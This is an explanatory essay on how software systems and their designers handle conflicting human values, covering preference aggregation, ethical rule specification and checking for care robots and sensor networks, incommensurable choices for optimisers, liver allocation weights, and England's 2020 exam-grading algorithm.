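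Companies that use this method don't have to hold an explicit vote. They often pool all the comparisons and fit a single numerical score to each answer. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the software will always find a winner, and its output may not show that people disagreed. If the raters in Mishra's example compared every pair of answers equally often, the usual way of fitting scores would put answer 2 first, 3 second and 1 last, although 55% of them prefer 1 to 2. This ranking violates the independence condition, since answer 1 ranks below answer 2 partly because of how each compares with answer 3.

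Mishra's use of Sen's theorem is less convincing. He imagines two raters ranking three answers about a political party: "fascist", "not fascist" and "complicated", meaning too complicated for either label. Rater A prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". Rater B prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". Mishra lets B's preference decide both between "complicated" and "fascist" and between "not fascist" and "complicated". But Sen's theorem is about rights that at least two people hold, and here only B holds any. The result is B's ranking, which overrides no preference the two share. Letting A decide between "complicated" and "fascist" would change nothing, because both raters prefer "complicated". To create a circle, B would also have to rank "fascist" above "not fascist", which is the opposite of B's opinion.

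Sen's theorem still holds, but it shows only that some combinations of preferences produce conflicts. It does not support Mishra's conclusion that any model trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. A model can also give different users different answers. If one student wants a tutor to avoid certain stereotypes and another doesn't mind them, the tutor can treat each as they wish. Mishra's other recommendation, to build models for particular groups instead of one model for everybody, relies on the same idea. Like the separate settings for the hamlets, it works for choices that affect only the people who make them.

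### Acting only where people agree

A rule could also do without a complete ranking. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) suggest that an AI system is aligned with society if it never contradicts choices people broadly agree on. Everyone on the hospital board might prefer any of the three changes to keeping software that crashes every week. Their shared ranking would be partial, with the old software last and the three changes unranked. Korinek and Balwit regard human rights as a common way of expressing such agreement, since rights protect a few important things and leave people free to differ about the rest.

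If everyone must agree, one person can block anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter, who is extremely rich, and Paul, who is destitute. Paul wants some of Peter's money and Peter wants to keep it, so a ranking that required unanimity could not recommend even a small transfer. Korinek and Balwit therefore allow a lower standard, such as near-universal agreement. This makes more choices possible but lets the group overrule a few people, who may be the ones a policy would harm.

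A lower standard can also make the shared ranking inconsistent. Suppose the standard is 90%. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, as few as 80% may prefer A to C. In that case, the rule would rank A above B and B above C, but would not rank A above C. With ten or more options, even a 90% standard can produce a cycle, in which each option ranks above the next and the last ranks above the first.

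Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as groups grow. The members of a club may agree on most things, a country on fewer, and humanity on only a few, such as avoiding extinction. A system that serves a small group will therefore have more guidance, but the group may agree on something that harms outsiders. For example, a company's staff and shareholders may all want its software to take customers from a rival. Korinek and Balwit think this is compatible with wider social norms as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. The wider society's ranking is less complete, but it has to set the limits within which smaller groups can follow their own.

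A partial ranking may be enough when people have agreed to leave a choice open, as with the design of a new product. When people still disagree, Korinek and Balwit accept that whatever the system does will be contentious, and they look to political institutions to settle the dispute. But triage software has to put the 25-year-old or the 80-year-old first even if society has not settled the question. Unless someone at the hospital decides, the order will depend on a default that the software's designers chose.

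## Can a system detect and negotiate value conflicts while it runs?

The theorems about combining values assume a fixed set of options. The hospital board had to choose between Fast, Welsh and Survey because it could afford nothing else. Engineers can sometimes do better by changing the options. A short questionnaire in both languages, for instance, might have satisfied the patient and the councillor. The engineers argue that values can be reconciled because software can detect a conflict when it arises, collect people's preferences, and help them find an option that all of them can accept.

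### An intermediary for each person

Boltz and colleagues propose an architecture that puts two pieces of software between people and a self-adaptive system. The first, the Connector, represents a person or group. It keeps a model of their soft ethics, negotiates for them and explains decisions to them, and only they control it. The second, the Mediator, checks compliance with hard ethics and looks for a trade-off between what people want and what the system needs to do its job. A hospital could combine several Mediators, each specialising in different rules. A neutral outside auditor, such as a body authorised by the state, checks that all the parts work correctly. The auditor watches the Mediator most closely, because the Mediator has to keep the service lawful even when the system behind it fails to.

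The man who is third in the queue and wants to give his place to someone older would tell the robot, and his Connector would add this wish to his model. The Mediator would consult the other patients' models and find an elderly woman in eighth place. It would then check whether the triage rules let a patient lower his own priority and whether data protection law permits this use of her age. If both allow it, the Mediator would propose the swap to the software that manages the queue, and the man's Connector would tell him the result. An ethics committee, acting as the auditor, could later examine how the Mediator handled such requests.

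This has clear advantages over guessing. The man states his own values, so the hospital has less need to infer them from a profile of people like him. Sometimes the Mediator could also satisfy everyone. If the woman were fourth and her case were as urgent as his, nobody would stand between them, and the swap would leave the other patients no worse off.

But she is eighth, and the four people between them have Connectors too. One of them may object, through their Connector, to waiting behind somebody whose case is less urgent. The Mediator then has to decide whether the objection outweighs the man's generosity, and the architecture includes no rule for this. Boltz and colleagues list negotiation protocols among the problems still to solve, along with who should own and run the Connectors and how to prevent abuse. For example, one patient might secretly sell another a place in the queue.

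Boltz and colleagues compare their design to a democracy, in which citizens have rights, society constantly makes trade-offs and watchdogs monitor the results. The comparison is weakest for the Mediator, because patients did not choose it and cannot vote it out if it strikes the wrong balance, as voters can with a government.

### Rules with exceptions

A Mediator needs the requirements in a form that software can check, and SLEEC rules provide one. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why. But if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

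The order of the exceptions therefore ranks the values. Modesty overrides the user's request, and relieving distress overrides modesty. Whoever wrote the rule chose this ranking for every user, including those who would be mortified afterwards.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how engineers, lawyers, ethicists and users can write such rules together. The group starts with a principle, such as autonomy, and chooses an observable sign of it, such as whether a person agrees aloud to receive help. They then link this sign to something the robot can detect and state what the robot must do. Each step can lose part of the original value. For example, someone may accept help because they are frightened of the robot, and the microphone will still record agreement.

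### Finding conflicts between rules

Once the rules have a precise meaning, a program can search for situations in which a system could not obey all of them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a vacuous conflict, a rule can never apply without another being broken, as would happen if one rule told a robot to photograph every visitor and another forbade it to take photographs. A situational conflict, such as the clash between DAISY's rules on examining patients of "religion X", arises only in some circumstances, so the people who write the rules are more likely to miss it.

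Calinescu and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes. If the person is lying on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person has not agreed to the call, in which case it must not call during that time. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call within three minutes of the fall, but the second forbids one until four minutes have passed. The proposed repair is to shorten the ban to one minute.

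A different tool, which checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purposes, reveals another fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot would never call for help for someone who had passed out. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive people. The robot must then be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

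The second repair almost fully reconciles the conflicting values, since it protects people who have passed out and takes nothing from those who can refuse. Less obviously, the first repair shortens the time the woman's refusal binds the robot from four minutes to one, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have saved her from the smoke and kept the full four minutes when there is no fire. A checker can confirm that both repairs are consistent, but it cannot determine which is better for her.

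A checker also depends on what people give it. If nobody had listed the rescue of unconscious people among the robot's purposes, the second tool would have found no fault. People can also disagree with rules that are consistent. A rule that always puts younger patients first could be consistent with every other rule in the hospital, and an 80-year-old could still have a good reason to reject it.

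Calinescu and colleagues accept that alignment with all relevant principles is "typically unattainable". They write that developers may have to cancel the system if the people involved cannot agree on requirements, and they count this as a positive outcome. Cancelling prevents a robot from violating people's norms, but it also means that no robot will call for help when a woman falls at home.

### When a patient narrows their consent

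Silva Junior and colleagues tested their method on a body sensor network, a self-adaptive system that monitors a patient's health. Sensors record vital signs, and a central hub combines them to detect emergencies. The system is also supposed to change what it monitors whenever the patient's consent changes. The researchers set out the system's goals and tasks, used software to translate them into SLEEC rules, and ran a checker.

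The checker found a situational conflict, which arises when a patient narrows their consent from full to partial tracking while the system is monitoring them outdoors. One rule then requires the system to stop outdoor tracking, but another requires it to continue once it has started. The control software cannot obey both, so it gets stuck. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and designers could easily miss the problem until a patient ran into it.

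The researchers then held a negotiation session with two experts in software requirements and the engineer responsible for the network. The engineer explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system and that halting the monitoring would defeat its main purpose. The group agreed that, under partial consent, the system would anonymise the data and transmit them differently. They then removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

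Whether this reconciled the two values depends on why the patient narrowed their consent. It might satisfy a patient who feared that strangers would learn their name, but it would not satisfy one who did not want a machine to record their walks. No patient took part in the session to explain the reason. If the checker ran again, it would no longer report this conflict, because the group had deleted the rule that expressed the objection.

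The group also assumed that the patient's consent was negotiable but the sensors could not be changed. Silva Junior and colleagues class privacy and autonomy as soft ethics, which allows trade-offs. But their specification lists healthcare and data protection regulations among the sources of the consent requirement, which would make it at least partly hard ethics. Sensors that a patient could switch off might have accommodated the refusal without compromising the rest of the system, but the new hardware would have cost money.

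The software diagnosed the conflict, but people did the negotiating while they were designing the system, before any patient wore it.

### Designing the conflict away

Redesign can do more than this case suggests. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel, 2011) argues that ethics can be a source of new technology as well as a constraint on it. It starts from moral overload, in which people have more obligations than they can meet. Whichever obligation they meet, they feel uncomfortable about having failed in another. This discomfort gives them a reason to change their circumstances so that they can meet both next time, for example by inventing something.

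*What Do We Have to Lose* illustrates overload with Jaap, a man who thinks he ought to fly to the United States to join a protest but cannot afford the ticket. A cheaper flight would solve his problem without anyone having to rank his obligations.

Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, reject the view, common in 2020, that people had to choose between protecting privacy and tracing infections. They call this a false dilemma because nobody had shown that one had to be given up for the other. Norway, Lithuania and Germany developed apps that collected data centrally, then abandoned them because of privacy concerns. Other apps used Bluetooth signals between phones to warn people who had been near an infected person. These apps needed very little data and no central collection, and more Europeans adopted them. The design that gave individuals more protection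 may also have done more for public health, since a warning app works only if people use it.

However, Ishmaev and colleagues claim only that some apparent dilemmas can be resolved. They warn that no app can replace testing and manual contact tracing, and that a legally voluntary app can be compulsory in practice, for instance if employers insist on it. The conflict between privacy and health then returns, even though the software has not changed. Anonymising data properly is much harder than collecting them, especially data about health and movement. A body sensor network collects both when it tracks a patient outdoors.

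Innovation also takes time. If two patients with chest pain need the only free heart monitor, the hospital may have a duty to buy another, but the new monitor will help later patients, not the one who has to wait today.

Other conflicts come from what the values themselves require, as when a hospital has to keep a patient's infection secret and also warn everyone at risk. Better technology can reduce this conflict without removing it. An anonymous Bluetooth alert can warn people without naming the patient, but someone who met only one person that week will know who infected them.

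Innovation also doesn't settle disagreements about who deserves priority. A second doctor would let the hospital treat the 25-year-old and the 80-year-old at once, but the hospital would have to decide who should go first again as soon as both doctors were busy.

### Enforcing rules on a working robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes SLEEC@run.time, a separate layer of software that applies ethical rules while a robot is operating. The layer turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm", works out which rules apply, and sends the robot tasks that override its existing plans. Staff can add or remove rules without rewriting the robot's other software, although this doesn't settle who may do so.

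The main example is a robot that helps people with diabetes follow a programme of diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Three of its nine rules deal with the training room door. Before a session with a patient who values privacy, the robot closes the door. If the room is too warm, it first asks whether it may leave the door open. If the patient agrees, the session begins. If not, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session does not start.

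Asking the patient may end the conflict, because some will care more about fresh air than about privacy. If the patient refuses, the rules sacrifice their exercise to protect their privacy and safety, though a fan might make this unnecessary. The designers list the principles that each outcome serves and sacrifices, which leaves a record of what the patient has lost.

The researchers tested the system on 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions. It selected the expected action every time and took 76 milliseconds on average. The delay grew steeply when they added many more clauses, but it stayed short for rule sets as large as those published so far. They also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot.

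These tests show that the software applies its rules quickly and accurately, but not that the rules are good, because the researchers derived the expected actions from the same rules. To check the rules, they interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, but no patients or nurses. The four did not always agree. One rule stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two of the experts thought it protected autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement, and the researchers also classified it as legal. Under the engineers' scheme, this classification can determine whether a rule is negotiable.

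The exceptions can also have surprising effects. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

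In SLEEC@run.time, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too. A patient who finished every repetition and then hurt their back would therefore see the next exercise. The researchers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's other software to handle severe problems. But in the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception whose condition is true takes precedence, so the same rule would call the nurse. People who approved the rule in plain English might not realise they had left this choice to a programmer.

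In SLEEC@run.time, the designers resolve conflicts between rules before the robot starts work, and the system does not negotiate. The designers assume the rules cover everything that matters to the people involved. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* suggests that a later version could let the robot and the user negotiate over what the robot should do.

### Ranking values by level

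Designers could also try to settle conflicts between scales in advance by ranking the scales. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a survey of more than 200 publications on AI agents and human values. They put universal values at the top, the values of nations, cultures and industries in the middle, and those of particular organisations at the bottom. Each level constrains the ones below it, so a hospital's policy could not override national values, and a nation's values could not override universal ones.

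Zeng and colleagues prefer to work from the top down because this makes the principles explicit and supports the legitimacy of AI governance. Systems that learn values from people's behaviour may also learn their biases. A fixed order is useful when the values at a lower level are clearly unacceptable, such as when a hospital's staff agree to treat foreigners last.

But the survey explicitly leaves out the values of individuals. Its lowest level is the organisation, so a patient's refusal of an examination would matter only if a higher level protected it. Universal values may well protect it, since most people accept that doctors need consent. They are less likely to protect a man's wish to give up his place in a queue, or a patient's wish to have the door closed.

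Ranking the levels also doesn't resolve conflicts within a level. Privacy and safety both have a claim to be universal, so the robot could not use the ranking to decide what to do about the door. And if a higher level always prevailed, a trivial national interest could defeat a serious local one. For example, slightly tidier national health records might outweigh the survival of Welsh in a town's hospital. Zeng and colleagues describe human values as elastic and dependent on context, which is a good reason not to apply their hierarchy too rigidly.

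### A drone over a village

Autili and colleagues doubt that designers can settle such priorities in advance, because people disagree about them and circumstances change. Some conflicts in their drone example appear only once the drone is in use. Suppose it surveys birds near a village, and a festival fills the field beneath its usual route. The only other route passes over nests in a season when the birds are easily frightened. The drone can fly over the crowd, fly over the nests, or stay on the ground and collect no data.

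Its operators should first look for a fourth option, such as flying the next morning or using a camera that can count birds but cannot show faces. If one of these works, the conflict was hard but not irreconcilable. If the count has to take place that day and the other camera is unavailable, someone's claim will go unmet.

Autili and colleagues want the system to negotiate in such cases without reducing privacy, wildlife and data quality to a single score. They note that most negotiation software is designed for bargaining over prices or scarce resources, and relies on the assumption that people can measure everything they want on one scale. Some of it deals with privacy, but by letting people exchange personal data for money. A villager might accept £20 for being filmed, but a neighbour may think that privacy should not be for sale, and money cannot compensate the birds for any harm.

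Autili and colleagues call these conflicts "often incommensurable", but they are describing clashes between kinds of value, and the term applies only to particular options. A flight that adds one blurred photograph and drives a whole colony from its nests is plainly worse than no flight, even though data and wildlife conflict there too. The label is more plausible if the flight would complete a ten-year record and disturb a few birds for an hour. Even then, the label would need support, for instance from the small improvement test. The paper provides no such support, and it leaves open how to resolve these conflicts.

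Another open question is how to include affected people who cannot or do not take part. The drone's battery may run out before residents can be consulted. A conservation agency could speak for the birds and the parish council for the residents, but the council may not know what residents think about drones, and it has no authority to speak for visitors. Autili and colleagues recognise that choices about who takes part and what they learn affect whether a negotiation is fair. The agency, the council and the operator might all accept a flight over the edge of the festival field, but a visitor whom the drone films changing into a costume behind a tent would have no reason to think the agreement had settled the matter.

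## Can an optimising system recognise a choice that has no best answer?

When the drone's operators cannot find a flight that everyone accepts, its software still has to choose a route or keep the drone on the ground. Such software usually optimises, which means it scores the options against its objectives and picks the one with the best score. If no option is actually best, it will still pick one, and its output may look the same as it would for an easy choice.

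### Weighted sums and Pareto frontiers

Engineers have two standard ways of pursuing several objectives at once. A weighted sum multiplies an option's score on each objective by a weight and adds the results into a single number. A Pareto frontier is the set of options for which improving one objective would worsen another.

In an invented example, a hospital scores two triage policies from 0 to 1 on speed and privacy. Policy A scores 0.80 for speed and 0.40 for privacy, while policy B scores 0.40 and 0.80. With equal weights, both total 0.60, so they tie. If a faster computer then raises A's speed score to 0.81, its total becomes 0.605 and the system must rank A higher. A nurse who thought the policies equally good should accept this result. But a nurse who could not rank them before may still be unable to, which is the mark of incommensurable options. No choice of weights can represent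 her judgement, because two totals must either be equal or differ, and if they differ the system ranks one policy higher.

The Pareto frontier includes both policies, before and after the improvement, because A is better on speed and B is better on privacy. The frontier would be the same whether the nurse refused to rank them or thought they were equally good. B would also stay on the frontier if its only alternative scored 0.79 on both objectives, although hardly anyone would give up so much speed for so little privacy.

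Weighted sums can also rule out compromises. A third policy that scored 0.55 on both objectives would be on the frontier with A and B. Its total would be 0.55 whatever the weights, but the higher of A and B would always total at least 0.60. The software would therefore never choose the compromise, even if it were the only policy that nobody strongly opposed.

### What an optimiser cannot identify

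Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify incommensurable options, and calls this the Identification Problem. One of Wang's examples is a self-driving car, which scores possible paths on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably in tests. The weights also divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, though nobody claims that they do so defensibly.

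Wang derives three problems for AI alignment. One of these, the blockage problem, is that many ways of aligning AI with human values need exact exchange rates between those values. Even if every expert in ethics agreed about which values matter and how to combine them, they might also agree that no exact rate between efficiency and fairness was correct, and an optimiser could not represent that view. The problem does not arise for people who care only about total welfare, or who rank their values in strict order of priority.

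The untrustworthiness problem is that people may hesitate to rely on a machine that never finds a choice hard, just as they would worry about Sartre's student if he had felt no difficulty. This is the weakest of the three problems. Wang admits that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs with the same limitation, though AI systems have wider uses and often less supervision.

The unreliability problem concerns systems that learn values from people's choices. A nurse who chose policy A may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after much thought. Her recorded choice is the same in each case, so software trained on it could apply a preference she never had to thousands of patients. A survey could let people answer that they cannot rank the options, but Wang doubts that many would reliably distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty. Researchers could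 instead improve one option slightly and ask people to choose again. That would help to detect ties, but it would not distinguish incommensurability from ignorance.

### Language models

A large language model can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang does not count this as identifying a hard choice. A model asked to choose between two holidays predicts text and will not take either holiday. Developers balance objectives such as accuracy and harmlessness when they train a model, but they combine them in weighted sums. Measuring how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers does not help either, because an even split may reflect a tie or a lack of information. Wang adds that economists who study models' choices assume that a model always either prefers one option or is indifferent, and concludes that no study has shown a model identifying incommensurability.

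The point about holidays is less convincing when a model acts for someone. The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic decided whose appointment to move, and a real patient would care about that decision whether or not the agent had desires. Researchers could test whether an agent flags the choices that careful people find unrankable, keeps flagging them when one option improves slightly, and does not flag easy choices. Wang would reply that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent has found incommensurability or is merely uncertain, but epistemicists raise the same doubt about people.

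### A panel of scoring models

Wang suggests a solution based on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. An agent could contain several scoring models, each with slightly different but permissible weights. If every model scored the same option highest, the agent would prefer that option. Otherwise, it would report a hard choice.

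With three models, the two triage policies would score as follows:

| Weight on speed | A | A with speed at 0.81 | A with speed at 0.90 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.580 | 0.585 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| 0.55 | 0.620 | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.580 |

The models differ in how they rank A and B, even when A's speed score rises to 0.81. At 0.90, they all rank A higher. The panel therefore behaves like the nurse, whom only a large improvement would persuade.

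Somebody still has to decide which weights are permissible. If the weights ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51, a speed score of 0.82 would be enough for A to win under every permissible weight. A hospital that wanted fewer hard choices could narrow the range, and people who disagree about the weights may well disagree about the range too.

The panel's output also does not show why its models disagree. Wang distinguishes the panel from robust optimisation, which considers a range of weights because the correct ones are unknown, whereas the panel is designed on the assumption that no single correct set exists. This difference is in how the designers interpret the weights, and the three models would give the same output if exactly one of them were right and nobody knew which. Wang's proposal therefore shows that software can report that a choice depends on contested weights, which would be useful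 to a hospital, but not that it can distinguish incommensurability from ignorance. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

### What to do with a hard choice

Wang considers three ways to proceed once a system has flagged a hard choice: a person decides, the system picks arbitrarily, or the system resolves the choice itself.

Ruth Chang favours stopping the machine until a person responds. This is sensible when choices are rare and there is time to make them, but a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Wang expects similar difficulties in financial trading, healthcare and war. Picking at random is fast, needs few resources and may be fair, but it seems inappropriate when much is at stake.

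Wang uses "resolving a choice" to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Sartre's student might do this by reconsidering what he wanted from life, which would make him a somewhat different person. Wang argues that AI agents cannot yet change their objectives in a comparable way (the Resolution Problem). Some systems adjust their own scoring, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

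Solving this problem may not be desirable. Wang notes that an agent able to revise its objectives might adopt harmful ones, that its decisions could become harder to explain, and that some trade-offs may be for people alone to make. But if people ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, those agents would need to do more than pick at random.

A choice that affects other people raises a further difficulty. The student had to live with the person he became. If triage software came to give speed more weight than privacy, a patient who lost privacy would have no more reason to accept the result than if a coin toss had decided it.

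### How far should a liver travel?

Liver allocation in the United States is an example of people using optimisation to explore a choice without letting it decide. For thirty years, the national transplant network divided the country into 58 areas, grouped into 11 regions, and mostly offered livers first to patients near the donor. Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan (2022), in *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation*, report that under this system, 15% of patients with urgency scores of 25 to 29 in Los Angeles received a transplant within 90 days, against 72% in Indianapolis. The scores run from 6 to 40 and reflect the risk of dying within three months. Sharing livers more widely would reduce such gaps, but it would also mean more flights, higher costs and more time between donor and patient.

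Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, used patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011 to simulate seven kinds of policy, running each version 20 times. Some policies redrew the districts, and others drew circles around the donor's hospital. Another kind had no boundaries for most patients and ranked them by this formula:

priority = urgency − λ × distance from the donor's hospital

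λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted from a patient's urgency score for each mile of distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 400 miles away, while another scores 30 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, the distant patient comes first, by 31 to 29.5. If λ is 0.02, the nearer patient comes first, by 29 to 27. The formula produces a ranking for any λ, but it cannot determine which λ is right.

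Wang introduces the case by asking how many deaths greater equality between regions would be worth. In the simulations, the main trade-off seems instead to have been between travel distance and these two goals. According to Akshat and colleagues, Bertsimas and colleagues' curves show that reducing either deaths or inequality between regions required more travel. Compared with the old regions, Akshat and colleagues' own redesign cut average annual deaths from 3,745 to 3,568 and reduced one measure of regional inequality by about 85%, while average travel rose from 199 to 258 nautical miles.

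Better information also reduced deaths in Bertsimas and colleagues' simulations. Replacing the usual urgency score with one based on machine learning prevented an average of 418 deaths a year, even under the existing districts. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, report that combining this score with a ranking that had no boundaries produced the fewest total deaths. They question whether doctors and patients would accept a "black box", which makes acceptance another objective.

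### Who chose

The network's board made the decision on 3 December 2018, after the government ordered it to stop using the old boundaries. It relied mainly on simulations by the official transplant registry. According to OPTN (2018), the network's own account, the main choice was between two schemes based on circles around the donor's hospital. One, Acuity Circles, sorted the sickest patients into narrower bands of urgency, so a very sick patient was more likely to come before a nearer patient who was less sick.

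The specialist committee had preferred the other scheme by 11 votes to 9, but the board voted 24 to 14 to replace it with Acuity Circles and then 30 to 7 to adopt the policy. The registry predicted that Acuity Circles would reduce the variance between areas in patients' typical urgency at transplant from 9.97 to 4.33, compared with 6.54 under the closest version of the rival scheme it had modelled. Acuity Circles was also expected to result in fewer deaths on the waiting list but require more flights. The board said it gave equality and deaths more weight than flights because equality and deaths affected patients most directly.

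Both schemes were on the Pareto frontier, since one gave patients better access and the other needed fewer flights. The minority disagreed, but the board's majority judged one scheme better and gave reasons, so it did not find them incommensurable. Two of the researchers were among five committee members who signed a letter supporting Acuity Circles: Ryutaro Hirose, who worked on Bertsimas and colleagues' simulations, and Sommer Gentry, who later worked on Akshat and colleagues' redesign.

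Some opponents objected on behalf of communities that wider sharing would take livers from poor rural areas and from places where more people donate. Kasiske and colleagues reply that livers should go to individuals, not regions, and that the registry had found little effect on patients grouped by education, insurance or how rural their area was. This finding weakens the argument that poor patients would lose. It does not resolve the objection of residents who think a community with many donors has earned some priority, because their objection is about who has a claim to the livers.

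The forecasts were also uncertain. Kasiske and colleagues say that the registry's simulations reliably predict only the direction of change. In an earlier reform, even the direction was wrong for one small group, the most urgent patients, whose death rate fell when the model had predicted a rise. A later study, *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation*, modelled how patients respond to a change of policy. It concluded that Acuity Circles led to more refused offers and less benefit from transplants than the previous policy, with about the same equality between areas. If so, the board may have given up efficiency without making areas more equal. That would be a factual mistake, which better evidence could correct.

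### Choosing weights in the open

Defenders of optimisation can reply that somebody must get the liver. OPTN cites evidence that most livers tolerate about ten hours in the cold before results noticeably worsen, which leaves no time for a long debate about each one. A board can spend months debating the allocation rule, so human review is much more practical for choosing λ than for choosing between two patients.

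Recognising a hard choice is useful even when a decision has to be made. It lets a hospital tell the patient who lost that her claim was no weaker than the other patient's and that a rule had to settle the choice. If the hospital looked only at the totals, it might wrongly tell her that the other patient had the better claim.

People can also choose weights openly and revise them. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (2022) proposes replacing hard boundaries with points for urgency, expected results, access and efficiency, so anyone could see how much each factor counted. Kasiske and colleagues expect such a system to still require difficult decisions but make them more transparent.

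Even so, a published weight may rest on a less visible judgement. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* describes using simulations to find weights that reduce total deaths without increasing travel. The computer can find those weights, but somebody had to decide that current travel was the right limit. If one more hour of flying would save a life, a patient could reasonably ask why the limit should not change.

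### Is there no correct weighting?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a stronger claim than Wang. Drawing on Berlin, Spizzirri argues that people cannot find the right weights because "there is no right weighting to know". A Pareto frontier only postpones the difficulty, because to act, the system must still pick one point on the frontier by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person.

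Spizzirri is right that no single score can represent every correct comparison if even one pair of options is incommensurable. But Spizzirri relies on Berlin for the claim that such pairs exist, and Berlin offered little argument for it. Spizzirri also moves too quickly from conflicts between values to the conclusion that they have no common measure.

Spizzirri also accepts that if there are objective moral facts, alignment would be a problem of estimation. There might then be a right weighting that nobody has found. The claim that no right weighting exists therefore depends on a disputed view of morality, and the difficulty of choosing weights cannot prove it.

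Even if no weighting is uniquely correct, some are wrong. A liver policy that gave no weight to deaths would be indefensible, and so would one that flew a liver across the country to a patient barely sicker than one next door. The permissible weightings may all agree on most pairs of patients. Where they agree, the lower-ranked patient loses for a reason that does not depend on whose weights the network used.

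Spizzirri mainly criticises specifications of values that stop responding to the activity they govern. Spizzirri instead recommends a system that resolves conflicts case by case and can revise its own concepts, but accepts that it would still have to act without a common measure. Spizzirri thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. A liver formula that a board regularly reviews seems to be such a tool.

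Patients on a waiting list may also have good reason to want the weights to stay fixed between reviews. If the software reconsidered how much distance should count each time a liver became available, two equally sick patients at the same distance could be given different priority on Monday and Tuesday, and neither could check whether the difference was justified.

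## What happened when deployed systems set individuals, communities and society against each other?

The network that allocates livers spent months choosing its formula. Other public bodies have dropped an algorithm's results within weeks of announcing them, because many people learned only then what they would lose.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, because of the coronavirus, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams, including the A levels that decide most university places in England. The regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades, which it describes in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Its first aim was to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam. The education secretary had also directed it to keep the overall distribution of grades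 close to that of earlier years, so that universities and employers could still rely on the grades.

Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. The estimates were generous. They would have given an A or A* to 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. Research suggested that teachers were better at ranking students than at predicting grades, so for most classes Ofqual used the ranking and set the estimates aside. For each subject in each school, its model followed three steps:

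1. Take the grades that the school's students had achieved in that subject in recent years.
2. Adjust this distribution if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. Give the highest grades to the students at the top of the teachers' ranking, and continue down the list.

If 10% of a school's physics students usually got an A or A*, and this year's 30 students had earlier results similar to their predecessors', the model would award three such grades. The student ranked fourth would get a B at best, even if her teachers rightly thought she deserved an A.

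The model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades teachers had assigned, or about 280,000, and raised just over 2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by a single grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

Statistics are unreliable for very small classes, so there Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' estimates or used them unchanged. This probably helped private schools, where small classes are common. The percentage of entries with an A or A* changed as follows:

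| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity and social background with those of earlier years and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. This finding was about groups, so the student ranked fourth could accept that poor students as a whole had done no worse than usual and still object that nobody had judged her own work.

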